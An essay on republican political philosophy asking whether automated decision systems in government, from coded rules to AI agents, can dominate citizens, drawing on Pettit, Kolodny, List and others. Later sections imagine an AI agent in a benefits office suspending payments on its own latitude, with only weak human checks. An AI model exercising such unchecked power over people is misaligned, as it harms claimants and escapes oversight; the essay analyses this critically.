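# Algorithmic domination in political institutions: whether automated decision systems can subordinate citizens

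## What is domination, and how do automated systems come to exercise public power?

Algorithmic domination is a term from political philosophy for the unfreedom of people who are subject to someone's unchecked power, where software determines how that power works. The term applies an idea from republicanism, a tradition of thought that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In this tradition, a person at another's mercy is unfree even if the other never interferes. The term applies this idea to governments' recent use of software to calculate benefits and taxes, rate people by the risk they pose, or choose whom officials will investigate.

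### The kindly slave master

The Roman word *dominatio* named the relation between a master, the *dominus*, and a slave. Modern republicans still begin from that relation, and they use the example of a kindly master to ask how free his slaves are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the master has a protected right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases and could whip them on a whim, but he means well and mostly leaves them alone.

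Isaiah Berlin's essay *Two Concepts of Liberty* made famous the theory that a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. On this theory, slaves whose master rarely interferes with them are fairly free. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner found the theory inadequate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the republican revival they led to that discontent. The slaves come and go as they like only because the master does not mind. If his temper changes, or a crueller heir inherits, nothing protects them. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) therefore identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other".

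A follower of Berlin could reply that the slaves' position is bad because they risk interference, so a kinder master makes them freer by reducing that risk. Pettit agrees that a greater risk gives people more to worry about, but he thinks the master's power to interfere is a separate ground for concern, which remains however small the risk becomes. Whether a reader sides with Berlin or Pettit probably depends on the case of a master so reliably gentle that the risk is close to nothing. If his slaves still have something to complain of, then defining freedom as non-interference leaves something out.

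### From a single choice to a whole person

Pettit's current definitions are in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), a paper for a seminar at New York University on 3 September 2026. It is a draft, so the wording may change. He starts with a single choice in which a person decides which of several options comes about. Another agent interferes in the choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Removal may take force or quieter means, such as control of the agenda. Replacement usually means attaching a penalty, and misrepresentation covers both deceit and manipulation. For example, an office that withdraws a licence removes an option, and one that fines people for late forms replaces the option of filing late with that of filing late and paying a fine.

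An agent dominates a person in a choice if the agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, even if the agent never does so. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire an employee for speaking out for or against the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. She has what Pettit calls latitude, but she lacks liberty because she speaks by the employer's permission.

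Such power is traditionally called "arbitrary", a word that misleads many readers. Pettit uses it descriptively, to mean roughly "unchecked". An official whom nobody can overrule has arbitrary power even if all her decisions are sensible. She would have much less of it if an independent tribunal could readily reverse her decisions, even if she decided foolishly. Pettit complains that critics who miss this think the republican definition contains a hidden moral judgment about which uses of power are good.

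Nearly everyone is exposed to somebody's power in some small matter, so Pettit needs a further test for when a person, as opposed to a choice, is dominated. He bases it on the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a given society. His examples from present-day societies include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, changing one's place of residence and getting access to material resources. The list varies with technology and culture. The law has to specify these liberties so that everyone can exercise them at once. A person is free if they have adequate security in these liberties, equally with other citizens, against anyone's power to interfere.

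Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have adequate security when they can look one another in the eye and the other's power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. The test does not require complete protection. A power to impose trivial penalties need not matter, and social norms or the prospect of being shunned may restrain the rich and strong where no statute does. Feelings do not determine who is free, since a timid person may cringe before someone who has no power over her and a brave one may defy a tyrant. People can therefore be dominated without knowing it. Pettit mentions someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over her basic liberties for a time. She was unfree during that period, though she felt no fear.

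Several critics think that defining domination by what others could do makes it inescapable. The political theorist Keith Dowding observed that for any person, there is always some coalition of others who could stop them from doing a given thing. If that is enough for domination, everyone is always unfree and the complaint loses its point. Pettit replies by distinguishing what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent might come to exist. The students in a lecture hall could together drive the professor out, but in an ordinary class no student has reason to expect the others to join in, so no group with the power to do it exists yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that diners in an expensive restaurant who see a homeless man come in are in a different position, since each can count on the other diners and the staff. Pettit's distinction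 excludes groups that merely might form, but it also commits him to the view that dominators know their own power, and philosophers dispute whether something without a will could qualify.

### Domination by the state

Republican thinkers have long distinguished domination by private parties, which the Romans called *dominium*, from domination by the state, or *imperium*. Pettit calls the first horizontal domination and the second vertical domination. People need law to protect them from private domination, but the state that makes and enforces the law may then dominate them itself.

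The two theories of freedom judge state interference differently. If freedom is non-interference, every tax and regulation reduces it, even when the reduction is justified. If freedom is non-domination, public interference reduces it only when the power behind the interference is unchecked, and Pettit holds that citizens can check that power if they share equally in controlling what the state does. For example, a benefits office might refuse a claim under rules that citizens have made and can change, and allow an appeal to an independent tribunal. The refusal interferes with the claimant, at least if they were counting on the money, but the office need not dominate them. A second office could dominate all its claimants without interfering with any of them, if it pays every claim on time but its director could stop any payment tomorrow without answering to anybody.

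The political philosopher Niko Kolodny accepts much of the republican view but thinks it misidentifies the wrong. He locates the wrong in subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. According to Pettit's account of Kolodny's 2023 book, a person can be subordinate because others have power over them, have more influence, or receive more unearned regard. Subordination exists only where the parties register the inequality in what they do or feel. Only natural persons can stand above or below one another, so the state as a body cannot subordinate anyone, though the people who run it can. Pettit objects that this makes goodwill too strong a remedy. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the banker Torvald has legal power over his wife Nora and dotes on her. Pettit argues that if subordination were the only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely goodwilled,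 and perhaps even regretting his power, yet Nora would still need his permission for anything that mattered. Pettit is defending his own theory, and he grants that both ideals may have their attractions. The difference matters for software because a computer program is not a natural person, so on Kolodny's account nobody can be subordinate to it, and any complaint has to concern the people behind it.

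### What the software does

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that an official uses to decide. Every such system runs on an algorithm, a set of instructions in a fixed order for performing a task. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays on Swedish public administration, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) point out that a laminated flowchart on an office wall is also an algorithm, and that all bureaucracy could be described this way because it consists of rules meant to give similar cases similar results. Offices therefore followed algorithms long before they had computers, but they now use very different kinds of software to do so, and these differences affect who can check what.

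The simplest kind applies coded rules. A programmer writes the conditions in a statute or regulation as instructions, for example to pay a certain amount if the applicant's income is below a set figure and the household has two children. The same facts always give the same result, and someone who can read the code can trace how that result came about. But the code can be wrong, and any mistake then affects every case the code applies to. The Swedish municipality of Gothenburg placed children in schools with an algorithm that its makers had miscoded. Vinge and Fjaestad add that nobody should expect law to be translated into code without loss, because whoever writes the code has to decide what the rule means.

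Statistical models score new cases using patterns that a program extracts from records of past cases, rather than rules that someone has written down. The score might estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend or where the police should expect crime. *The Automated Welfare State* (Carney, 2023) describes how agencies have more recently begun to use such risk models to reshape routine administrative decisions. In *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, Hans de Zwart distinguishes the two kinds of system by their form of reasoning, which is rule-based in coded systems and example-based in statistical ones. On his account, the authority of statistical systems rests on patterns that no legislature stated. He concludes that public bodies should prefer rules for high-stakes decisions, though he doubts that rules alone are enough for legitimate government.

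A statistical score differs from other automated systems in where its rule came from, so the systems should not be sorted by complexity. Sparks and Jayaram, two philosophers who are more hopeful about automation, note that it ranges from very simple rules to highly complicated calculations. A tax code written as software can be enormously complicated and still consist of rules that somebody enacted.

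Generative systems, which produce text in reply to a request, are harder to classify. They use large language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of writing. According to Vinge and Fjaestad, rule-based software can reproduce the predictability that bureaucracy aims at, but generative systems hardly can. Many citizens already deal with their local authorities through chatbots. If a chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she is not entitled to a benefit, and so she never applies, she loses the option as surely as if an official had refused her, though most people would not call the chatbot's answer a decision. It is doubtful that this counts as interference in Pettit's sense, because his examples of misrepresentation are deceit and manipulation, and an unintended error is neither.

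AI agents go a step further. These are programs, usually built around a language model, that take a goal and carry out several steps towards it, choosing the later steps in the light of what the earlier ones produced. Imagine one in a benefits office. It opens a claimant's file and requests her earnings from the tax authority. It notices a mismatch, writes to her for an explanation, and suspends the payment when no reply comes within ten days. A rule may govern each step, but no official drew up the sequence, and the decision that hurts the claimant may depend on a small choice several steps back. (The word "agent" is computing jargon here. It does not settle whether such a program is an agent in the philosophers' sense, something with a will of its own.)

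Any of these programs can either decide or advise. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone's approval. In decision support, an official sees a score or a proposed decision and has the last word. This difference is clear in law but may be slight in practice. Vinge and Fjaestad observe that people tend to trust what machines produce, and that an individual employee often finds it difficult, sometimes impossible, to reject a system's proposal. They infer that the distinction has no substance in practice. That claim is too general, since an official with time, training and her manager's backing is better able to reject a proposal than one with none of these. Still, the difficulty they describe is a reason to classify systems by their effect. A system is a *ruling algorithm* if its output settles, in law or only in practice, how the state uses its power over citizens.

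### How public power passes into code

Parliaments seldom vote to hand power to a program. As Vinge and Fjaestad describe it, citizens delegate decisions to elected representatives and public institutions, and expect to be able to see what they have delegated and how others decide in their name. The institutions then move their procedures into software piece by piece. Each piece may look like an ordinary technical improvement and leave the statute unchanged, but together they amount to a large change. A private company often writes the code, so choices about how to interpret the law pass to people whom no voter appointed and whom the agency may not be able to supervise closely.

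"Algocracy" is the usual word for government of this kind. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher defines algocratic governance as any use of data mining to "nudge, manipulate, constrain and structure" what people do. This definition covers private companies as well as states. He thinks that many of the more interesting forms began in private business and later passed into government, and he gives predictive policing and the scoring of offenders as examples. Vinge and Fjaestad use the word more narrowly, for a bureaucracy whose rules have become code that citizens cannot understand. A supermarket app that steers its customers would count as algocracy on Danaher's definition, but a transparent program that merely adds up pension contributions hardly would.

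Danaher's 2017 essay shows that republicans had begun to worry about such systems before algorithmic domination was widely discussed. He was responding to an article on mass surveillance in which Hoye and Monaghan argued that people whom the state watches indiscriminately must adapt to norms that the law barely expresses, much as a slave adapts to a master's moods. Danaher reconstructed their argument in two premises. The first is that freedom requires robust protection from arbitrary interference in the core areas of life. The second is that algocratic governance, at least where it involves mass surveillance, makes such interference possible. He admitted that the second premise needed more defence, and Pettit's distinction shows where it does. The risk that a government *might* one day misuse its data is worrying in proportion to its likelihood, but to establish domination one would have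 to show that some body already has the power to use the data against people more or less as it likes.

The fullest definition of "algorithmic domination" comes from the study of work. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, examined companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose apps assign jobs to drivers and couriers and set their pay. On their definition, a person is subject to algorithmic domination if and only if they are subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines, wholly or in part, how that power operates. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a human having to interpret or decide anything, though human overseers may still adjust the system.

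Muldoon and Raekstad trace the effect through the ordinary powers of a manager. Managers control information, and in one study of Uber the drivers had to accept or decline a trip without knowing the destination. Managers also assign tasks, which apps do partly through dynamic pricing, changing the pay for a job from moment to moment in ways that workers cannot contest. Using Pettit's notation, Muldoon and Raekstad describe a worker who could choose between X, Y and Z but now chooses between X, Y and "Z-minus", which is Z at lower pay. The change is an interference even if she takes Z-minus anyway. Managers also judge performance, and some workers have found that an algorithm had deleted their accounts without warning or any right of challenge. Software extends these powers further than a human supervisor could, since a human gets tired and can watch only so many people. If domination depends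 on how far one party can interfere without the other's control, this extension increases it.

Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the owners and managers who install the software and keep it running are the ones who dominate, not the software itself. They leave open whether anything other than an agent could dominate. In their view, the software augments existing powers rather than creating a radically new one. They contrast this with CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives that has its own software for matching couriers with orders and calculating routes. The couriers own the business and can decide together what goals the app should be designed to meet. Much the same kind of program could therefore be used to dominate workers in one firm but not in another.

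Other writers have since extended the idea to the state. De Zwart applies non-domination to prediction in public institutions, and *Robotic Officials and Freedom as Non-Domination* (2026), an article in a Polish political science journal, uses the term "algorithmic domination" for the dependence that opaque automated decisions may create between citizens and public administration. The charge is graver against a state than against a firm in one respect, because a driver can log off, even if she must then find another boss, but hardly anyone can escape the jurisdiction of every state. It is also harder to prove. Muldoon and Raekstad could assume that app workers do not control the companies, since the companies hardly claim otherwise. A democratic state claims that its citizens do control it, through elections, courts and public argument, and in some places and on some matters the claim is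 partly true. Muldoon and Raekstad's definition also requires a dominating power to exist before the algorithm is introduced, and a tax office does not meet that condition just by calculating everyone's bill by computer. The critic has to show that citizens never had an adequate check on the office, or that they had one and the software weakened it.

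## Can a system without a will dominate anyone?

Muldoon and Raekstad left open whether only agents can dominate. The question matters more for governments because, if software cannot dominate, a state that replaces an official with a program has removed one possible dominator. In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Sparks and Jayaram recommend automation to republicans partly for this reason.

### The argument from the missing will

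Some argue that no automated system dominates anyone, however much harm it does. They reason that domination requires an agent who can interfere in a person's choices intentionally and arbitrarily, whereas automated systems are not agents and have neither wills nor intentions.

Sparks and Jayaram take the premise about agents from Pettit's earlier work. Domination is a relation between parties, so it requires an agent who dominates. On this view, a capitalist system does not dominate people, though it may put them under pressures that narrow their choices. The requirement of intention also separates domination from the effects of nature and chance. A landslide that blocks the only road out of a village removes options just as a hostile army would, but it does not dominate the villagers. Pettit still holds that only agents interfere, and he disagrees with theorists who think that an agent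 can interfere without knowing it.

In support of the premise about software, Sparks and Jayaram point out that a program has no moods and does not care whether anyone defers to it. A claimant has reason to keep quiet around a caseworker who can make trouble for her, but not around a program. This is a real advantage by the standard of Pettit's eyeball test. She may still be afraid, and if the program stops payments whenever her earnings vary, she may turn down extra shifts to keep them steady. Sparks and Jayaram could answer that this is prudence, like keeping away from a cliff edge, and that the eyeball test concerns fear of somebody's power.

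Even if both premises are true, they show only that the software itself does not dominate anyone. Sparks and Jayaram also infer that replacing an official with a program should leave citizens less dominated. That follows only if the official's power has disappeared rather than passed to someone else.

### Lotteries, inherited law and machines

Kolodny's theory gives people who care about equality a second version of the argument. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of Kolodny's book, explains that on his theory inequalities between people matter less if, for example, they cover few areas of life or people can escape them without great difficulty. But since only natural persons can rank above one another, a machine that rules people does not place them beneath it, however wide its reach.

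Sparks and Jayaram reach the same conclusion by drawing on a 2014 article in which Kolodny compared ways to give people equal influence over a decision. A "positive" procedure, such as a vote, gives everyone some influence. A "merely equal" procedure, such as a lottery, makes people equal by giving none of them any. A lottery may suit a military draft, and a vote may suit the choice of a president. But in general Kolodny sees a reason to prefer merely equal procedures, because an interest group can capture a vote and set itself above everyone else. He also writes favourably of inherited laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past". The living have no continuing social relations with the dead, so the dead cannot be their superiors. The dead cannot apply their own laws, but Sparks and Jayaram suggest that machines could apply them without becoming anyone's superior.

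The comparison with a lottery is weak. A lottery sets nobody above anyone else because nobody influences the draw. Claimants have no influence over a risk score, but the agency that ordered it and the company that built it have a great deal. They resemble organisers of a draft lottery who choose which names go into the draw. Inherited law is a closer parallel because its makers are gone, but living legislators can repeal it, so they exercise power when they leave it in force. An agency does the same when it keeps an old program running. Kolodny would look for superiors among these people, since he describes the state as "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

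Kolodny's book also contains a distinction that bears on the machine itself. As Pettit reports it, people might object to being subject to the state because it holds the alien power of a superior individual, or because it holds alien power of any kind, whether the holder is "natural or artificial, individual or collective". The first complaint can be met by ensuring that the power no longer belongs to a superior, even if it remains alien. Kolodny thinks the second could be met only if the state's commands were somehow commands that people gave themselves, which he considers impossible. Pettit thinks it is enough for citizens to share equally in controlling the state.

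If a program set everyone's taxes in a town and nobody, not even the councillors, could alter it, no resident would rank below another because of it, so there would be no superior to complain about. Everyone would still be subject to a power that none of them controlled. Kolodny accepts that subjection to alien power may be objectionable, though he finds subordination the more obvious wrong. He has states and corporations in mind when he speaks of artificial holders of power, and he assumes that they have wills, so his distinction between subordination and subjection to alien power does not prove that a program could hold alien power. But if a program could, nobody could defend it by pointing out that it is not a superior.

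Sharp questions the theory behind this version of the argument. Kolodny grounds people's claims to have their situation improved in familiar interests, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but he names no interest behind the claim against inferiority. Sharp wonders whether what hierarchies do to people's agency and flourishing might explain that claim, although he admits he does not know how the explanation would go. If so, the restriction to natural persons looks less secure, because people living under a program they had no say over might suffer much the same damage.

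### The people behind the system

The most direct reply to the no-will argument is that people can use a program without a will to dominate others, just as they can use a whip. Even if both of the argument's premises are true, somebody chose what the program should count, paid for it and switched it on. Sparks and Jayaram consider this objection and answer it in two ways.

They first compare automation with rule *by* law, in which rulers use laws as instruments of their own power. They argue that even this is better than rule by whim, because a ruler who sets criteria in advance does not decide each case as he pleases. They quote the republican theorist Frank Lovett, who holds that once public rules bind a powerful group, the people below it know what to expect, can plan their lives and need not curry favour. Lovett thinks this reduces domination.

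Following fixed rules may well reduce domination, but only to a limited extent. If the kindly slave master writes out a list of offences and punishments and gives it to an overseer who follows it to the letter, the slaves can plan ahead, and flattering the overseer would be pointless. But the master can still rewrite the list at any time. An agency may be in a similar position if it can change a threshold in its software without a vote in parliament, and perhaps without telling anyone. The benefit Lovett describes also depends on the rules being public, because people cannot plan around criteria they have never seen.

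Sparks and Jayaram concede more in the other answer, accepting that many republicans would reject automation that merely transmitted the will of administrators. Their example is a bank whose lending algorithm encodes the bankers' interests. Customers do not choose the bankers and cannot contest the decisions, and the bank does not rely on reasons that everyone could accept. But the people's representatives, or officials to whom they had delegated the task, could introduce a public system that let citizens contest its results and gave weight only to factors that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that such a system would be a tool of public purposes.

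But in this reply they no longer rely on the program's lack of a will. Neither the bank's software nor the public agency's has a will, yet the bank's customers are subject to an alien will and the citizens are not. The only difference is who controls the people in charge. This seems to me the decisive point for most systems now in government, because identifiable people commissioned them and can change them.

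Whether a system dominates anyone is less clear when nobody chose the result. No official in Gothenburg wanted the school placements that the city's miscoded algorithm produced. The error was an accident, as when a clerk misfiles a form, but the municipality had power over school places whether or not the code worked. It dominated parents only if they lacked an adequate check on that power.

A program that nobody understands any more is a harder case. Pettit holds that dominators must be aware of their power, since someone who does not know they have the means to interfere cannot, strictly speaking, interfere at will. The staff who run the program know they could switch it off, but they may have no idea how to make it treat a particular claimant differently. They can then choose whether to keep it running but not much else, and the claimant seems to be subject to a power that nobody fully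 holds.

### Domination without a dominator

Some republicans would say that the claimant may still be dominated. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, reaches a similar view through a puzzle about a man who holds up a visitor at gunpoint in a park. Pettit counts this as domination, but it is unclear whom the man dominates. If the ability to interfere is enough, he dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, "domination" becomes another word for interference. Pettit's awareness condition excludes visitors the mugger has not seen, but Gädeke thinks the puzzle remains.

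Her solution is that a power to interfere amounts to domination only if social norms and practices sustain it. Suppose the park is in a society that tolerates the mugging of women. The mugger dominates the women he has noticed because he will get away with robbing them even if others see him. He could shoot the men too, but he does not dominate them because the authorities would punish him. In a society without sexist norms, an ordinary mugger would endanger everyone in the park but would not dominate any of them.

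Gädeke uses the term "interpersonal domination" for the mugger's power over the women he has noticed. She adds a systemic form, in which norms deny people equal standing even when no particular person has power over them. Her example is a woman in a sexist society who avoids relationships with men, works at a helpdesk for women and lives in a women's housing project. The woman still has no say over norms that define her as an object of male desire. Countless people sustain those norms through their everyday conduct, though none of them individually dominates her.

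The philosopher Vincent Chiao, whom Sparks and Jayaram quote, also thinks the wrong lies in status. He objects to a law of slavery because it makes one person the inferior of another, not because it exposes the slave to possible interference. Caste is perhaps the clearest case, since its rules make lower castes inferior even if no member of a higher caste ever acts on a whim. Sparks and Jayaram concede that republicans who understand domination this way have no special reason to favour automation, since removing human wills from administration does not raise anyone's status.

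Suppose a fraud-detection program refers claims from one immigrant district to investigators far more often than claims from elsewhere. No official bears the residents any ill will, but other agencies and employers come to regard them as probable cheats. On a structural view, the residents can complain of domination without identifying a culprit. Drivers fined by a speed camera have no such complaint if it fines everyone who breaks the limit. The structural objection therefore applies to systems that help keep a group in an inferior position, not to automation as such.

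Gädeke's account does not make the software a dominator. By a "system" she means a set of norms and practices, and she denies that it has any power beyond the agents who act within it. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it could dominate people without anyone's support. A structural source of power is also not enough for domination. She notes that a judge's power has a structural basis too, and that the judge dominates only if there are no effective controls on that power.

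Radical republicans, who look for domination in markets and social hierarchies as well as in individuals, have applied similar ideas to digital platforms. They worry more about dependence on infrastructure than about any single order from a company. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many European governments relied on Google and Apple for contact-tracing apps, so even people who avoided these companies as customers might encounter their technology in a public service. Radical republicans also worry that long use leads people to take such arrangements for granted. But people get used to good institutions too. One answer is that habituation is domination when a select group shapes norms in its own interest, though this again requires an agent.

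Defenders of the agent-centred view think that domination always involves an agent who dominates. According to Gädeke, Pettit holds that unjust structures make domination easier but do not dominate anyone. On this view, a woman who avoids men in a sexist society risks domination but is dominated only when some man acquires power over her. Lovett imagines an island where a few masters own many slaves, until the masters repent and sail away. Lovett argues that nobody dominates the people left behind any longer, though they may be malnourished for years.

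I doubt that Lovett's island settles the question. When the masters leave, the people who upheld the norms of slavery leave with them, so the structure disappears too. A better test would keep the structure and remove only the individuals with power. Suppose every official who deals with the immigrant district comes under strict independent control, but the program's classification stays in use and people outside the district still act on it. An agent-centred republican would say the officials no longer dominate the residents, though other people might. A structural republican would say the residents may still lack equal standing even if nobody in particular has power over them.

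Part of this disagreement is about the word "domination". Pettit recognises that people can suffer structural injustice for which nobody is to blame, and he thinks they have a complaint against the state if it could put things right. Other positions fall between the two camps. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that some intentional agents have structural power, contrary to the common intuition that agents have power only through what they intentionally do. If he is right, critics of a structure can sometimes identify a powerful agent without showing that the agent did anything.

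### Programs as agents

One can also reject the premise that automated systems are not agents. Pettit and Kolodny both accept that corporations and states, which are not natural persons, can dominate people. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares such bodies with artificial systems. An earlier book on group agency by List and Pettit uses a robot as its opening example of an agent.

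List defines an intentional agent by three conditions. It has states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which function as desires or goals. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets all three. None of the conditions mentions a brain or feelings.

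List argues that some organised groups really are agents, on the grounds that social scientists cannot explain what these groups do without treating them as agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, and theorists of international relations model states as players in a game. If an explanation needs some property, he argues, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar test, under which something is an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. The test excludes volcanoes, which physical laws explain better. List thinks that robots and other artificial systems can pass, but that some of the weaker ones are best seen as advanced tools.

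Most of the software that governments have used on citizens consists of tools, so the premise that these systems are not agents is safe. Reading a tax calculator's code shows what it will do, and attributing a desire for revenue to it would add nothing. A model that scores prisoners for the risk of reoffending produces a number and does nothing else.

The AI agents of 2026 are different. The imagined agent in the benefits office has a record of the claimant's earnings and a goal of resolving mismatches, and it acts on both when it suspends her payment. The easiest way to predict its next step is to ask what would serve that goal, given what it has found. It therefore seems to meet List's conditions about as well as a firm does, provided it keeps to the goal fairly reliably.

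Pettit's account of agency supports the same conclusion. He counts any system as an agent if it reliably brings about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Plan-taking agents have a ready response for each of a limited range of situations, like a team of lifesavers trained for cramp, rip currents and sharp rocks. Plan-making agents work out what to do in an open range of situations, like the local council that employs the lifesavers. A program of coded rules is at most a plan-taker, while an AI agent that composes its own sequence of steps is closer to a plan-maker. In earlier work Pettit attributed a will only to plan-making agents, but he sets that restriction aside in his 2026 paper.

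On Pettit's view, an agent can dominate people even if others gave it its goal, depending on how much latitude it has in pursuing that goal. This answers the objection that an AI agent has no will of its own because people gave it its goal. The council gave the lifesavers their task, but Pettit says that they would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A coded rule does not dominate anyone, even if a generous definition makes the program an agent, because it stops a payment when certain conditions hold and cannot do otherwise. An AI agent that may suspend payments whenever this seems useful has some of that latitude.

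Pettit's condition that dominators must be aware of their power is harder to apply. It might require conscious awareness, and List considers conscious machines very hypothetical. His comparison with corporations is little help here, because a ministry knows that it can cut benefits because its officials know, and an AI agent has no human members. But the condition might require only that the agent represents its power and can use that representation when choosing what to do. Developers ordinarily give an AI agent a description of the actions it can take, which in a benefits office might include suspending a payment. Pettit does not discuss software, but the weaker reading fits his reasoning better. He excludes agents who are ignorant of their means because they cannot use them at will, and an AI agent with such a description can use its means.

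Even so, an AI agent would dominate claimants only if its power over them were largely unchecked. If a caseworker examines every proposed suspension and can easily refuse it, the agent has little power. If the office can only switch the agent off, claimants may be worse off than before, because they are subject to both the office and the agent, much as slaves may be subject to both an owner and an overseer whom the owner could dismiss but never watches. Public bodies decide how much authority to give these agents, and one that only drafts letters for officials to sign cannot interfere at will.

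Sparks and Jayaram argued that people cannot sensibly blame or resent an automated process. They mentioned advanced AI only in a footnote, where they allowed that this would be false of a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but called that case remote from their concerns. It is still fair to set the exception aside for coded rules and risk scores. For AI agents, it is fair only if a will requires consciousness or the ability to answer for one's actions. List distinguishes intentional agency from moral agency, which also requires a capacity for normative reasoning. On Pettit's account, domination requires only intentional agency. A program could therefore dominate people well before it made sense to blame it.

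### Whom may a citizen complain of?

Suppose that a claimant's payment stops and she believes she has been dominated, whether or not the decision was correct. If the no-will argument were the whole truth, she would have suffered a loss without being dominated, like someone whose house was damaged in a storm. She could still complain to the state. Pettit points out that nature may leave some people unable to earn a living, and that a new technology may make hard-earned skills worthless, without anyone having wronged them. The state is then the right body to complain to because only it is in a position to help, but its role is closer to a bystander's than an offender's.

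She has a stronger complaint if people with unchecked power are behind the program. On Pettit's view, she can complain about the agency as a body, even if each employee followed instructions. On Kolodny's view, her complaint has to be that she stands below the ministers and managers who decide what the agency does, not below the agency itself. Either complaint may be hard to pursue in practice. Sparks and Jayaram observe that the further a designer is from a decision, the easier it is to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and that this claim is sometimes justified. It is a better defence against blame for a particular mistake than against a complaint of domination, since the agency has power over her whether or not anyone foresaw what the program would do.

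The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people may resent institutions that dominate them or make domination possible, as well as individual dominators. Residents of the immigrant district could make a structural complaint of this kind about the classification and the habits that have developed around it. Perhaps only the state can change these, but many other people help sustain them, and dismissing the program's manager would not be a remedy.

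If the program dominates the claimant, she can truthfully complain that it does, but complaining to the program gains her nothing unless it can respond to reasons and put things right. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to be moral agents or someone else has agreed to take over liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding the group that takes on the liability responsible. Such grounds exist when a public authority gives an AI agent power over people's benefits, because the authority chose to give that power and can take it back. The claimant may therefore hold the authority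 to account even if the program has a will of its own.

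## Does automation reduce officials' power over citizens or move it?

The best argument that automation reduces officials' power, rather than passing it to someone else, starts with the choices the law leaves to the people who apply it.

### Why republicans might want less discretion

Applying a law requires discretion, because someone has to decide whether it covers the case, what its words mean there and what follows from them. Sparks and Jayaram think this discretion brings back the domination that the rule of law should prevent. Even under excellent laws, a claimant may depend on how one official reads a vague phrase.

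Sparks and Jayaram's main example is the standard of "reasonable suspicion" for police searches. Even if every citizen had an equal say in adopting the standard, it rested on reasons everyone could accept, and anyone searched could complain, whoever heard the complaint would often defer to the officer because the phrase is vague. The officer would still decide, and the person she stopped could only hope that she decided well. Sparks and Jayaram quote Justice William Douglas, who dissented when the United States Supreme Court upheld such searches in *Terry v. Ohio*. He warned of a regime in which the police could pick up a citizen "whenever they do not like the cut of his jib".

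Pettit denies that discretion must dominate anyone, and Sparks and Jayaram find four conditions in his earlier work under which it does not. First, people can contest the decision, and officials who abuse their position face punishment. Second, the society has good reason, by its own standards, to trust the officials. Third, citizens share equal influence over the laws that constrain them. Fourth, those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept or at least see as relevant. Someone who loses out under these conditions has had "tough luck", in Pettit's phrase, and the decision is not a sign that officials bear her ill will or that richer and better-connected people have arranged it.

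Sparks and Jayaram answer that the search could satisfy all four conditions and still leave a person at the officer's mercy. This is doubtful. The example is persuasive because the people who hear complaints defer to the police, but if they do, nobody can effectively contest a search, and the first condition fails. Their other answer is more modest and harder to dispute. They argue that even if the conditions would make discretion harmless, governments seldom meet them, and trust in the police is especially hard to secure. In *Taming the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on republicanism and bureaucracy, Yang (2024) similarly argues that republicans usually rely on legislation to control officials, but that legislation neither constrains nor guides them effectively.

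Yang responds by asking what virtues officials need. Sparks and Jayaram would rather remove officials' discretion. They expect Pettit to say that discretion is unavoidable, since a state that could not apply its laws would leave citizens free to dominate one another, which is worse. They think this defence is weakening because software can now apply many rules without an official. They also consider a republican, Sharon, who values discretion because it brings in expertise and fits abstract laws to concrete cases. They reply that these are reasons to expect better decisions, but that even a wise official still has power over the claimant.

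A program's designers also decide what information it receives. If it receives no recordings of claimants, it cannot take into account an accent that a caseworker may find hard to ignore, though a postcode may carry some of the same information.

Research on services for homeless people gives mixed evidence about how capricious officials are. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) found that the providers it studied decided very consistently. They typically made the standard decision for more vulnerable households and kept their discretionary decisions for less vulnerable ones. Pokharel and Das (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, found that in one such system officials overrode the official recommendation most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Their model treats exceptions as something that officials ration over a fixed period, so the pattern may have a sensible explanation. Even so, a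 family that needs an exception later in the week or the fiscal year may be less likely to get one.

A caseworker who treats everyone alike out of conviction could stop doing so tomorrow, so the argument for removing her discretion holds even if she uses it well. But the argument depends on where that discretion goes.

### From the counter to the design office

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described how these officials disappeared from two Dutch agencies.

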